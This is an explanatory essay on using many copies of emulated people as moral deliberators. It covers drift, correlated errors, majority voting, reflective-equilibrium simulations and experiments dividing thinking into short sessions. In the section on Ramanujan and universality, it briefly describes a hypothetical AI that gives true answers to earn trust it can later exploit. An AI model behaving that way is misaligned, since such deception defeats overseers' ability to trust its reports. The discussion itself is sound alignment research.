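An ensemble also gives a rough picture of what Yudkowsky calls spread. A person's extrapolated wishes have spread when several outcomes are reasonably likely, because the result depends on chance, unknown details or something too hard to compute. For example, someone might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Yudkowsky distinguishes this from muddle, where a person would not want the banana if they got it but would complain if they didn't. The 36 to 12 split among the settlement judges suggests spread. If every judge turned against whichever option humanity was about to choose, that would be muddle, and more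 copies would not help.

More thought can reduce spread or increase it. Yudkowsky imagines somebody who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City but would predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person. But somebody who hasn't decided what kind of person to become may be unpredictable in many later choices. *CEV*, an online post about Yudkowsky's proposal, stresses the second possibility and claims that agreement becomes harder the further one extrapolates. A reader replied that it would be better to first find what people's wishes have in common and extrapolate only from there. Operators could do this by starting their long-running judges from the points on which the week-long judges agreed. But the week-long judges may agree only because none of them has had time to question those points.

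When spread is large, Yudkowsky wants the AI system to leave options open and wait for people to decide. He also requires less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. For example, if people's distant future selves will probably attach huge value to cheesecake for reasons that nobody today can understand, that is a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes but not to fill their lives with them. If there is too much spread and muddle, the system should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

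For settlement, this caution is a reason to answer "not yet", because humanity can launch ships later but cannot call them back. A firm warning from twelve judges might be enough to delay the ships, and launching them would take more than a bare majority. But twelve stubborn judges could then block settlement indefinitely, which is also a choice about the long-term future.

Yudkowsky rejected a simple majority vote even for combining the wishes of humanity. A weak, confused preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. The 48 judges are all versions of one person, so even if they were unanimous, the operators would not know what anybody else would conclude.

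### What might explain agreement or disagreement

Suppose all 48 judges say no. The best explanation would be that they all found the same sound argument against settlement. But a shared bias, such as an unusually fearful mood on the day of the scan, would produce the same result. So would a common attractor, a conclusion that deliberators tend to reach from many starting points, whether or not it is correct.

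In Carlsmith's example of an attractor, people who spend time in a machine that produces bliss come regularly to see such time as the highest good, because the experience rewards their brains so strongly. The operators could scan a thousand people on a thousand different days, and all of them might agree after using the machine. They might have discovered how good the experience is or become addicted to it. Carlsmith also mentions that an idea might take over every idealised version of a person, whatever precautions they take, and still be wrong in some sense.

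Further runs can help separate these explanations. If the operators remove the recall argument from the briefings and the judges still say no with the same confidence, that argument was probably not their reason. If the operators use a scan from a calmer day and the agreement disappears, the original judges probably shared a bias. An attractor is harder to detect because it can survive a change of scan. The operators could keep some copies away from a suspect experience and compare them with the rest. But a difference would only show that the experience changes minds, not that it distorts them, since a good education changes minds too.

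Disagreement is just as ambiguous. It may be noise, for instance if small accidents in a session change a judge's verdict. Rerunning the session with slightly different random numbers might reveal this. If the same briefing then produces "yes" in some runs and "no" in others, with no pattern in the conditions, taking a majority vote is sensible.

The question may have no single answer. Some judges might take "soon" to mean this century, while others take it to mean the next ten thousand years. The operators can fix this ambiguity by asking a more precise question, but that will not help if the considerations on each side are so evenly balanced, or so hard to compare, that neither answer is better.

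Copies of the same judge may also disagree because more than one ideal is defensible. One group of copies may care most about the freedom of people who want to leave, and another about keeping humanity able to make decisions together. Suppose the groups agree about all the facts and each can state the other's case to the other's satisfaction, but neither changes its mind. Running more copies would then give a better estimate of how often the judge ends up in each group, but would not show which group to follow.

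Copies of an emulated human can also disagree for a reason that might not apply to a purpose-built AI system. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that people care about their own lives in particular, so copies of one person can have conflicting interests. A judge who expects a place on the first ship may vote differently from an otherwise identical judge who expects deletion.

### Is there a fact about which procedure is right?

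Carlsmith's main argument suggests that there may be many defensible ideals, however carefully the operators work. He examines what he calls idealizing subjectivism, the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, an idealised version of that person would value it. An ensemble of judges could be one way to specify the idealised version. But if the ensemble's conclusion is what makes something valuable, nobody can check that conclusion against an independent answer, so a great deal depends on choosing the right procedure.

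Carlsmith contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose goal is written in one identifiable part of its program. Engineers could make the robot more intelligent and check that its goal stayed the same, but they could not do this with a person, whose values are not stored in a separate part of the mind.

Carlsmith finds full information the most attractive standard for choosing a procedure, but he thinks the order in which somebody reads books and has experiences could lead them to very different values, even if they eventually read and experience everything. Full information also doesn't determine how a person should weigh two conflicting desires. Relying on the person's present preferences about procedures is difficult too, because these may conflict and the person may be mistaken about them. Letting the idealised person choose the procedure is circular, like telling a group to pick a voting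 system by using the best voting system. People's approval of a procedure after going through it isn't enough either, since somebody whom a brainwasher has taught to love paperclips may well approve of the brainwashing.

He applies the point to copies by supposing that what is valuable for him is whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, and that ten more copies must spend a thousand years approving every step. He then asks why he shouldn't use a hundred copies, a billion years, or more levels of checking. Every limit seems arbitrary, because a longer process might find a mistake that a shorter one missed.

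Suppose one ensemble of copies of the settlement judge deliberates in a quiet monastery and another in a busy port. The monastery judges unanimously say no and the port judges unanimously say yes. Both groups have all the facts, and each is glad it deliberated where it did. If idealizing subjectivism is true and no procedure is privileged, perhaps neither group has got anything wrong.

The argument is weaker against using ensembles as practical tools. Carlsmith says he is not objecting to a process that a person would merely prefer to their present judgement. He also allows that different procedures might converge, or that partial agreement might be enough. For example, hardly any plausible idealised version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks, so he can be fairly confident that doing so would be a mistake. A commenter on the essay suggested advancing in small steps, each approved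 at the one before, until the most obvious and urgent problems are dealt with. This seems a reasonable way to start, though the commenter expected it to lead eventually to the same hard questions about which procedures are best.

A moral realist of the kind discussed here would reject the starting point, because they hold that some things are valuable independently of anyone's attitudes. *The despair of normative realism bot* describes a strong version, non-naturalism, on which there are moral facts beyond all the facts about the natural world. If this is true, the monastery and the port cannot both be right about settlement. Carlsmith cites the philosopher David Enoch's comparison that the ideal judge of the time is the person whose judgement tracks the time. Likewise, the best procedure for deliberators would be the one most likely to find the moral truth, whatever anybody thinks of it.

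This answers the charge that the choice of procedure must be arbitrary, but it does not tell operators which procedure to choose. They cannot test judges the way people test a clock against other clocks and the sun, because there is no agreed list of moral truths to test them against. Operators could borrow standards of reasoning that work in mathematics and science, but Carlsmith asks why a standard such as simplicity should apply to ethics if there are no ethical truths to find. A realist can answer this better than a subjectivist can, since methods that find truth in one field may find it in another, but the realist is hoping for this more than arguing for it.

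Realists also differ on whether ideal judges would agree. In a reply to a comment, Carlsmith distinguishes internalist realism, on which a person's idealised attitudes always converge on what is valuable, from externalist realism, on which they sometimes do not. Only an internalist can treat agreement among truly ideal judges as a guarantee that they are right, and the operators would still have to show that their judges were close to ideal. Agreement would not prove realism either. *AGI and Lock-in* says that many philosophically ambitious institutions might converge because some form of moral realism is true, or because of an argument that similar reasoners across a very large universe should cooperate.

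The dispute affects what operators should do after the monastery and the port disagree. Realists have a reason to keep searching because, in their view, at least one group has made an error that better conditions might expose. Subjectivists should also look for errors of fact and logic, but they may eventually have to accept that none remain and choose which group to follow. Carlsmith thinks people have to make such choices for themselves and can use their idealised selves as advisers.

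### Should copies talk before they vote?

*AGI and Lock-in* recommends both discussion and independent votes but does not say which should come first. Each judge has heard a different summary, so starting with discussion lets them pool what they have learned. Yudkowsky also thought it wrong to extrapolate a person as if they made their decisions alone in a padded cell, since people normally develop around other people.

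But discussion lets a mistake spread among copies of the same mind. If judge 7 invents a clever fallacy and explains it to the other 47, the operators may get 48 votes that contain little more information than one. Ordinary committees have this problem too, but their members usually have different blind spots.

It therefore seems better for each judge to record a private verdict, with reasons and a confidence level, before they talk to each other. They can then discuss the question and vote again, and the operators can keep both results. Suppose the first vote is 36 to 12 against settlement and the second is 47 to 1. The minority may have changed their minds because they had missed a fact about the speed of the ships, or because they were tired of arguing with three times as many people who sounded just like them.

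Saved states let the operators test this in a way that no ordinary committee can. They write down the argument that supposedly changed the minority's minds and show it to fresh copies, who receive the minority's original briefings but know nothing about the discussion or the votes. If most of the fresh copies also answer no, the argument is probably persuasive by itself, although it may exploit a weakness that all the copies share. If most answer yes, as the minority first did, social pressure is the more likely explanation.

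Advice on briefings needs similar care because it lets copies influence one another before the first vote. An adviser who already opposes settlement may put the recall argument first without intending any bias. The operators could recruit advisers who have reached opposite verdicts, use both versions of the briefing, and keep the advisers out of the vote. They should also recruit some advisers who have not reached a verdict, since committed advisers on opposite sides may leave out a consideration that neither finds useful.

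## Models of drift, copying and agreement

The benefit of another copy or a shorter session depends on the kind of error the operators want to remove. A small model illustrates this, with numbers chosen for convenience because nobody has measured any of its quantities in an emulation.

Suppose the settlement judge ends each session with a score from 0 to 100 for how strongly it favours settlement, and suppose for now that one score is correct. After a session of t years, the judge's score differs from the correct one by

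error(t) = b + d·t + σ·√t·Z.

The term b is shared bias, which is the same in every copy from the start and doesn't change during the session. The term d·t is directional drift, which shifts every copy by d points a year in the same direction. Isolation could cause this if it made anyone gloomier. The last term is random drift, which comes from accidents that differ between sessions. Z is a random number with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of 1, so σ is the typical size of random drift after one year.

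Random drift grows with the square root of time because random changes partly cancel. If each year adds an independent change with variance σ² (the square of its standard deviation), the total variance after t years is tσ², so the standard deviation is σ√t. A century therefore produces ten times as much random drift as a year, but a hundred times as much directional drift, which grows in proportion to time.

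### Ten years in one session or in ten

Suppose b is 5 points, d is 1 point a year and σ is 2 points. The operators can run one session of ten subjective years, or they can run ten one-year sessions, each starting from day zero, and average the ten scores. Two other arrangements help show where the improvement comes from.

| Arrangement | Shared bias | Directional drift | Random drift (standard deviation) |
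|---|---|---|---|
| One ten-year session | 5 | 10 | 6.3 |
| Average of ten ten-year sessions | 5 | 10 | 2.0 |
| One one-year session | 5 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Average of ten one-year sessions | 5 | 1 | 0.6 |

The average of the ten short sessions has a tenth of the random drift of the one long session. Shortening each session divides random drift by √10, or about 3.2, and averaging ten independent results divides it by √10 again. Directional drift also falls tenfold, but only because each session is shorter, since averaging ten long sessions leaves it at 10 points. Shared bias is 5 points in every row, and in the last row it makes up most of the remaining error.

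Real drift may not follow these curves. If a judge tends to recover from bad moods, random drift levels off and short sessions gain less than in the table. If one change leads to another, as when a judge joins a movement and then makes all its friends there, drift speeds up and short sessions gain more. Short sessions do worst if most drift happens at the start. Waking up as software might disturb the judge badly for a week and hardly at all after that. A judge in a ten-year session would have time to recover, while a judge reset every Friday would do all its thinking in that first week.

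### Drift that travels in the notes

The ten short sessions in the table share no information. Once each session leaves a handover note for the next, some of the drift can pass through the note. Let r be the fraction of the accumulated drift that the next reader picks up, and let x(k) be the drift at the end of session k. Each session adds its own push of d, so

x(k+1) = r·x(k) + d.

Starting from no drift, the total after k sessions is d·(1 + r + r² + … + rᵏ⁻¹) = d·(1 − rᵏ)/(1 − r). If r is less than 1, rᵏ approaches zero and the total approaches d/(1 − r). At r = 0.9 that limit is 10d, and the judge's drift reaches nine-tenths of it after 22 sessions. So if the notes pass on 90 per cent of the drift, ten one-year sessions produce about 6.5 points of directional drift, compared with 10 for the long session.

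At r = 1 the total drift is k·d, which grows without limit, just as if the operators had paused the judge and resumed it without any reset. The fraction r could even exceed 1 if each reader takes the writer's conclusion a little further than the writer did. This seems possible for a note that praises boldness, for example, because its reader may try to be bolder than its writer. With r = 1.1, fifty sessions produce a drift of about 1,164d, compared with 50d without any reset.

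Small reductions in r matter most when r is close to 1. Reducing it from 0.99 to 0.98 halves the eventual drift, from 100d to 50d. Operators could estimate r by giving a fresh copy a note from a judge whose score is known to have moved by 20 points. If the fresh copy's score then moves by 18 points, r is about 0.9. This estimate would include proper learning as well as drift.

### When reading fills the week

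Notes also take time to read. Suppose sessions last seven days, the first judge has nothing to read, and each session adds 0.05 days (72 minutes) to the reading time of the next. Since 7/0.05 = 140, the judge after 140 sessions needs the whole week to read the record and has no time to add to it. By then the judges have spent 980 days, about 493 of them on new thinking and the rest on reading.

This is slightly too pessimistic, because judges with less time to think would presumably write shorter notes. Suppose instead that each day of new thinking adds 1/140 of a day, or about ten minutes, to the reading. The reading then never quite fills the week, but the total amount of thought can never exceed 980 days, or less than three years, because the record of that much thought would take a week to read. At the same rate, a judge would need a session of about 71 years to read the record of ten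 thousand years of thought.

Operators can avoid the limit by condensing the record or by giving each copy only part of it, as in Christiano's tree of consultations. Condensing may lower r if it removes a misleading passage, but may raise r if it removes evidence that would have shown such a passage to be misleading.

A judge who lacks the understanding that notes cannot convey will make mistakes even if it has drifted very little. Suppose that after t years this inexperience adds 9/t points of error in the same direction as the drift. Together, inexperience and directional drift then add 9/t + t points of error, which is 10 after one year, 6 after three years and 10.9 after ten. The best session length is three years. In general, if inexperience adds g/t points and directional drift adds dt, the best length is √(g/d) years. Nobody knows g or d for moral deliberation, or whether a curve of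 this shape is roughly right. But if both errors exist, the shortest session is not necessarily the safest.

### A hundred copies that count as two

The averages so far were calculated on the assumption that random errors in different sessions are independent. But copies of one mind will often make the same mistakes, which limits how much a large ensemble can help.

Let the errors of n copies each have variance s², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two copies. A ρ of 0 means that one copy's error is no help in predicting another's, and a ρ of 1 means that the errors are identical. The variance of the sum contains n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of ρs², one for each ordered pair of copies. Dividing by n² gives

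variance of the average = s²·(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

The average of m independent copies would have a variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of copies,

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 100 copies and ρ = 0.5, m = 100/50.5, or about two. Ten copies give m ≈ 1.8, so the other ninety add very little. m stays below 1/ρ however many copies the operators run. Even at ρ = 0.1, a hundred copies give an m of only about nine.

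The copies' errors are correlated because of what the copies share, such as the scan and the setting. If these shared errors vary as much between possible projects as individual errors vary between copies within a project, the correlation ρ is 0.5. The operators of a single project cannot estimate ρ from how much their copies disagree, because a shared error moves all the scores together. They need different scans or questions with known answers. Experiments that ask one living person the same question repeatedly offer some guidance, as do tests on copies of one language model.

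Increasing the variety of saved states helps more than adding copies. Suppose the operators scan ten people and run ten copies of each, with a correlation of 0.5 between copies of the same person and none between different people. Each group of ten then counts as 1.8 independent judges, and all hundred copies count as about 18. People from the same society would also share some errors, so 18 is an upper estimate.

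### What a majority can show

For a yes-or-no question, the operators may count votes instead of averaging scores. The usual argument for majority voting is Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose one of two answers is correct, and each voter independently has the same probability p of choosing it. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

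If three voters are each independently right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65 per cent of the time. For 11 voters, adding the chances that six, seven, and so on up to eleven are right gives about 75 per cent. But if each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of 11 is right about 25 per cent of the time, which is less often than a single voter.

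Shared bias can make a large ensemble worse than a single copy. Suppose the judge is in a sound state of mind in half of all possible scans, and each copy from those scans is right 80 per cent of the time. In the other half, the judge is in an unsound state, and each copy is right 40 per cent of the time. A single copy from a random scan is then right 60 per cent of the time. The majority of 11 copies from one scan is right about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for 11 independent voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time. With 101 copies the figure falls to about 51 per cent, because the majority is almost always right when the scan is sound and almost always wrong when it is not.

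The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer. If Carlsmith's subjectivist is right and several ideals are defensible, "right 60 per cent of the time" may have no meaning for the settlement question. Voting still makes the result depend less on chance. If a fresh judge says no in 60 per cent of sessions, a majority vote across 11 independent sessions will come out as no about 75 per cent of the time. The vote shows what this judge usually concludes, provided that the operators count every run and do not repeat the vote until they like the result.

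### Simulated agents that adjust principles and judgements

These formulas treat a conclusion as a number that accidents push up or down, and leave out the reasoning that leads to it. Reflective equilibrium is a well-known philosophical account of how such reasoning should go. A person starts with judgements about particular cases, looks for principles that explain them, gives up some judgements that don't fit, and revises the principles again until the judgements and principles agree. An online comment, *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, pointed out that one person might have several end points, depending on the order in which they consider arguments, or none if their views keep changing.

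Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned the account into a computer model. An agent in this model has a fixed list of sentences about one topic and a fixed set of valid arguments that connect them. It accepts some sentences, called its commitments, and also holds a theory, which is a small set of sentences that serve as principles. The program rates the combination on three measures. Account (A) is how closely the theory's consequences match the commitments. Systematicity (S) is higher when a few principles have many consequences. Faithfulness (F) is higher when the agent has given up fewer of its initial commitments. The overall rating is

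wA·A + wS·S + wF·F,

where the three weights add up to 1. The program keeps the commitments fixed and finds the theory with the highest rating, then keeps that theory fixed and finds the best commitments. It repeats these steps until neither changes, and settles ties at random.

An example from Beisbart and colleagues shows how a single mind can reach opposite conclusions without any drift. Two of its seven sentences are rival principles that cannot both be true. For the settlement judge, one might be that later generations must keep their choices open, and the other that people may go wherever they like. The agent starts with five judgements. Each principle explains three of them, contradicts one and has no bearing on one, so the two principles are equally good. The program first picks a theory made up of one principle and the judgement it has no bearing on, then drops that judgement from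 the theory to make it simpler. Which principle remains depends on chance. When Beisbart and colleagues reversed one of the five starting judgements, the principles were no longer tied and the agent had only one best end point.

They also ran two sets of 500 simulations, varying the starting commitments in the first and the weights in the second. The agents stopped at a state with the highest possible rating in 95 per cent of cases in the first set and 88 per cent in the second. The rating measures how well the agent's views fit together and how far they have moved. An agent can get the highest rating with a coherent set of false beliefs.

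### Do agents with different starting points converge?

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used the same model to measure how often agents end up agreeing. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments over seven sentences and gave each two random sets of starting commitments, making 26,000 set-ups. He then considered only full equilibria, which are end points that have the highest possible rating and where the commitments exactly match the theory's consequences. In 13,621 set-ups the agent could reach at least one full equilibrium, and in 10,440 of those, or 77 per cent, it could reach only one.

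Agents with different starting commitments agreed much less often. In 2,444 pairs, each agent had exactly one full equilibrium, and the two agents shared the same one in 648 of those pairs, about 27 per cent. Copies from one saved state resemble a single agent that the program runs repeatedly, while emulations of different people resemble the paired agents. If emulations behave like the agents in the model, copies will often agree where two different people would not, and much of their agreement will come from the shared starting point.

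The 77 per cent also leaves out almost half of the set-ups, in which the agent reached no full equilibrium. Freivogel reasonably excluded these because he wanted to know whether justified end points can differ, and an agent that stops short of full equilibrium still has room to improve. But operators would have to deal with judges who stop short, so it matters to them that only 40 per cent of all set-ups led to a single full equilibrium.

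Agents who don't reach identical conclusions may still hold views that can all be true together. The share of pairs that were compatible in this sense rose from 7 per cent at the start to 31 per cent at the end. The starting figure is low partly because the agents began with random commitments, and a pair counts as incompatible if either agent contradicts itself. Freivogel suspects that systematicity explains the increase, because it rules out most complicated theories. When he gave systematicity a weight of 0.55, compatible pairs rose from 18 to 57 per cent. When he gave it 0.10, they rose only from 13 to 23 per cent, although he also gave faithfulness much more weight in that version. An ensemble of judges might likewise agree because they all like simple theories, which is helpful only if the truth about settlement is simple.

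In another set of simulations, he used 30 sets of arguments and started agents from all 2,186 possible sets of commitments in each. Typically, about 870 of these starting points led to a full equilibrium, and together they reached only 22 different ones. So reflection removed most of the variety. Yet in all 30 cases, whenever some agents accepted a sentence at the end, others rejected it. With a wide enough range of starting points, both "yes" and "no" on settlement would therefore remain coherent conclusions.

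### When the order of cases matters

The agents in these simulations consider the whole topic at every step, so they cannot be swayed by which case they meet first. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models agents that take one case at a time. A case is a string of yes-or-no features. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the number of features on which another case can differ from the central one and still fall under the principle. Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, the agent can change the central case or the tolerance, suppress the intuition, or postpone the case.

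Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten agents who never communicated. When the agents started with different principles, they reached almost ten different equilibria. When they all started with the same principle, they still tended to separate, more so as the share of cases with intuitions rose, because each conflict gave them another choice. They also separated more when each agent had its own order of cases. The number of equilibria stayed low only when the agents shared a starting principle, a usual way of resolving conflicts, a ranking of features, a proportion of intuitions and an order of cases. Even then, occasional random choices could separate them.

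The two researchers thought it very unlikely that real people would share so much. Copies from one saved state would automatically share nearly all of it, except the order of cases, which the operators control. An ensemble whose members all hear the cases in the same order may therefore agree closely, then split once the operators vary the order between copies.

The model probably exaggerates how lasting such splits are. Its agents can never reopen a case after accepting or rejecting it, a rule that Baumgaertner and Lassiter adopted to guarantee that every agent reaches an equilibrium. An early accident therefore restricts every later choice, whereas a human judge can reconsider. But a judge who can always reconsider might never finish. Beisbart and colleagues' agents also always stop, because their rating cannot fall and the number of possible states is finite. Neither model can therefore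 test whether a person's views would keep changing without settling.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who communicate would agree sooner, and compare this to courts that follow earlier rulings. Handover notes could work the same way. Later sessions would respect the first session's decisions and reach fewer different conclusions, but they would also preserve anything the first session decided by accident. In the earlier formula, r for the notes would be close to 1.

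### Small steps and missed conclusions

*Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) compares four versions of the model by Beisbart and colleagues, on topics of six to nine sentences. Two versions consider every possible theory or set of commitments at each step. The other two change only one sentence at a time, which takes far less computing. The chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points* reports that about three-quarters of the end points in the first two versions had the highest possible rating. In the one-sentence versions, the share was between 33 and 54 per cent, depending on the version and on how one counts runs that reach the same end point, and it fell as topics grew larger.

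A simulated agent that takes small steps can get stuck at a view that no single change would improve, even though changing several judgements together would. A deliberator in short sessions may face a similar difficulty, since a week may be long enough to correct one principle but too short to revise a whole outlook. The comparison is loose because the simulated agents differ in the size of their steps, not in how long they have to think.

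The chapter also reports that, when the researchers followed every possible random choice, an agent could reach between 14 and 49 per cent of the highest-rated states from its starting point, depending on the version. Operators who rerun one saved state with different random numbers could therefore miss more than half of the conclusions that are equally good by the judge's standards. They could look for the others by starting some copies from conclusions that no earlier run had reached and testing whether those conclusions hold up.

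How often any of this would happen to an emulated person is unknown. Freivogel and Cacean say in their report's *Summary* that their results depend heavily on the set-up and give no solid basis for extrapolating to larger topics. Even one philosopher's article on runaway trolleys takes 25 sentences to represent, which gives about 850 billion possible sets of commitments. The simulated agents diverge only because of their starting views, their rules and chance. Emulated judges would have moods, companions and memories as further sources of disagreement.

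## Experiments on thinking divided among short sessions

Simulated agents often get stuck when they can change only one sentence at a time. People may get stuck similarly if each has only a few minutes with a problem, and researchers can test this without emulating anyone. Several critics expected the short sessions in Shulman's and Christiano's designs to lose a great deal. The experiments so far support part of that worry, but they mostly used problems whose answers are much easier to mark than answers to moral questions.

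### What separate copies cannot pool

Hanson answered Shulman in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He thought that relying on brief copies of one central emulation could greatly reduce innovation. Copies that work on different tasks adapt to those tasks, and there may be no easy way to combine their adaptations in one mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the best copy for that task.

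Suppose it takes the settlement judge ten years to learn the physics of starships and another ten to learn how isolated societies govern themselves. One copy could study both subjects, but its values would then have twenty years to drift. Two copies could study one subject each, but then neither would know both, and the operators cannot merge two brains the way programmers merge two edits of a file. Someone who knew both might notice that any colony small enough to launch is too small to sustain a free government. Neither specialist is likely to notice this alone, and a fresh judge who reads their reports may not think to ask about it.

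Hanson expected that copies of one intensely trained emulation would do all the work within some range of tasks, and that their shared values would make coordination a bit easier. He also warned that parts of a large system that adapt to different conditions may develop different goals, and that finding and correcting these differences could be expensive. If so, the specialists who have learned the most would also need the most checking.

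### Understanding that no single copy has

Yudkowsky raised a more basic objection in a written exchange with Christiano about AI systems that imitate people. As he understood the plan, each imitation would work for at most a day, because nobody could collect enough examples of people working for a month. Operators of emulations would not need such examples, but they might choose the same limit because of drift.

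He imagined a copy that starts the day knowing only arithmetic and is clever enough to understand algebra by evening. He asked how any number of such copies could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that depends on second derivatives. He picked this example because no everyday comparison explains the method well enough for somebody to build anything with it. Every copy's day would end before it could learn the calculus the method requires. The copies might still produce the invention by following instructions, as clerks could carry out a computer program by hand, but none of them would understand what they were making.

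This would also weaken the copies' influence over the result. If a thousand kind and honest clerks each carry out one step of a program, their kindness has no effect on what the program does. Even if they are free to refuse a step, they don't know which one to refuse. Similarly, a thousand copies of the judge might each approve a small calculation and together produce a settlement plan that any one of them would have rejected had it understood the whole plan. Yudkowsky was more comfortable with a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano, which he thought could do good things, though it might still go wrong.

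Christiano replied that he was not assuming that a system made of well-meaning parts must be well-meaning. He thought bad aims result from specific optimization pressures, such as a search that rewards whatever wins approval. He wanted to start with weak agents that did no harmful optimization, combine them into a more capable system without introducing any, and repeat the process. He agreed that well-meaning agents could carry out harmful optimization together, and that his method would have failed if they did.

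Christiano also agreed that his method could do no better than letting one person think for as long as they liked. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he thought that people, even those with only a short time, would eventually converge on good enough answers. Yudkowsky doubted that they would. Christiano described their disagreement as being about whether cognitive work can be divided. He hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results and running the experiment.

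### Ramanujan's continued fraction

Some people reach correct answers without being able to explain how. Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* gives the example of the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who recorded nearly 3,900 results. A friend once asked him to find a house on a street numbered from 1 to n, with n between 50 and 500, such that the house numbers to its left add up to the same total as those to its right. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the whole class of such problems. He said he knew as soon as he heard the puzzle that the answer was a continued fraction, and then asked himself which one.

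Anyone with a calculator can check the answer. The house is number 204 on a street of 288, and the house numbers on each side of it add up to 20,706. Zhu accepted that written steps are good enough for checking Ramanujan's results, most of which other mathematicians have since proved. But he saw no reason to think that written steps could reproduce the intuition that led Ramanujan to them. Mathematicians have studied Ramanujan's notebooks for decades, and as far as Zhu knew, none of them had learned to reason as Ramanujan did.

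Zhu was questioning a property that Christiano had tried to define in *Towards formalizing universality*. Roughly, a question-answering system is universal if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. If HCH had this property, a tree of copies would know whatever a theorem-proving program with Ramanujan's intuition knew.

Christiano answered that such a system may use an intuition because it works. One copy can look up how often the program's earlier claims were true, and another can use that record to decide how far to trust a new claim. He thought the hard cases were those in which the program's answers do not reveal something happening inside it. For example, it might give true answers to earn trust it can exploit later.

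One reader was not satisfied with the use of track records. Suppose the copies are trying to decide whether the program is always right or is right only when somebody can check. Both hypotheses predict the same perfect record, so a thousand correct theorems would not change the odds between them.

A moral judge has no such record. After twenty years of study, the judge might feel sure that a proposed charter for a colony would humiliate the people born under it, but be unable to say why. The operators could check the judge's forecasts about fuel or population. Accurate forecasts would show that it had studied carefully, but would be little evidence that it can tell what humiliates people.

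### Ten minutes each on a programming problem

The experiment most like a chain of short sessions ran from September to November 2018. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, describes how 103 volunteer programmers took turns at problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematical insight and a working program. The first player worked on a problem for ten minutes, keeping notes in a shared document and writing code in a shared editor. A player who had seen none of this work then took over the notes and code, and so on until somebody found the right answer, which the website could confirm automatically.

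The players started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for a total of 48 hours over 288 turns, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem. But the turns were spread unevenly, and 15 problems had chains of five people or fewer, so some chains ended before using the time a single person might need.

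The trial also had no proper control group of similar programmers solving the same problems alone under the same conditions. Goldhaber and Evans therefore concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person. Players might have become better at dividing up problems and writing notes with practice.

The individual chains are more informative than the success rate. In the longest, 41 players worked for almost seven hours in all, and one wrong line of code was still there at the end. Finding it required understanding the whole program, which was hard to do in ten minutes. On another problem, the answer was off by only about a hundred-millionth. One player remembered opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the entire turn reading. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a job that required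 no knowledge of the larger problem, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

A critic of divided thinking later passed on another participant's account that people kept repeating one another's work until somebody, usually the same person, ignored the document and solved the whole problem in a single turn. This account is second-hand and may be exaggerated. If it is right, some of the successes came from one talented player and are little evidence about how well dividing the work succeeds. A group of copies would include such a player only if the person copied was one.

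Emulated copies should find handovers easier than these strangers did, because they would share habits, abbreviations and a sense of what needs explaining. The player who described the ten-page document said the relay felt a lot like returning to their own project after a break. However, copies would also share blind spots, so they may be worse than strangers at finding a wrong line of code.

If a moral question would take one mind ten years, weekly resets would divide it far more finely than the relay divided its puzzles. A subjective week is about a thousand times as long as a relay turn, but the moral question is also much larger than a puzzle. Each relay player had between a ninth and a half of the time that one person would supposedly need for the whole problem. The same fractions of ten years would be sessions of about one to five years.

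### Judging an argument one step at a time

Short sessions might be good for checking answers even if they are poor for finding them. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested this with reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was either at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert then argued for the claim using smaller claims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. The judges never saw the review. In the divided version, each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if all its steps passed.

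Ought collected 2,722 judgements and compared the divided arguments with two simpler versions. In one, judges saw the claim with no evidence. In the other, they also saw quotations for and against the claim, but no smaller claims in between.

| What each judge saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
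| One step of a larger argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

The divided checks let through only one false claim but also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. This result overstates the checks' accuracy, because Ought chose the pass marks afterwards to suit the data. For the divided arguments, the best rule was to reject a claim if roughly the lowest estimate for any step was below 23 per cent. A more ordinary rule, which required the 25th percentile of the estimates to reach 50 per cent, was right less than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for calling every claim false. Judges who saw the same step often disagreed widely, so a small change in the rule could change the verdict.

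Dividing an argument into more steps can also lead judges to reject more sound arguments when every step must pass. If judges accept each sound step 90 per cent of the time, independently, a sound argument passes about 66 per cent of the time with four steps and about 12 per cent with twenty. To accept 90 per cent of sound twenty-step arguments, judges would have to accept about 99.5 per cent of sound steps. Ought hoped that larger trees with simpler steps would improve accuracy. This is possible, but the steps would have to become much easier to judge.

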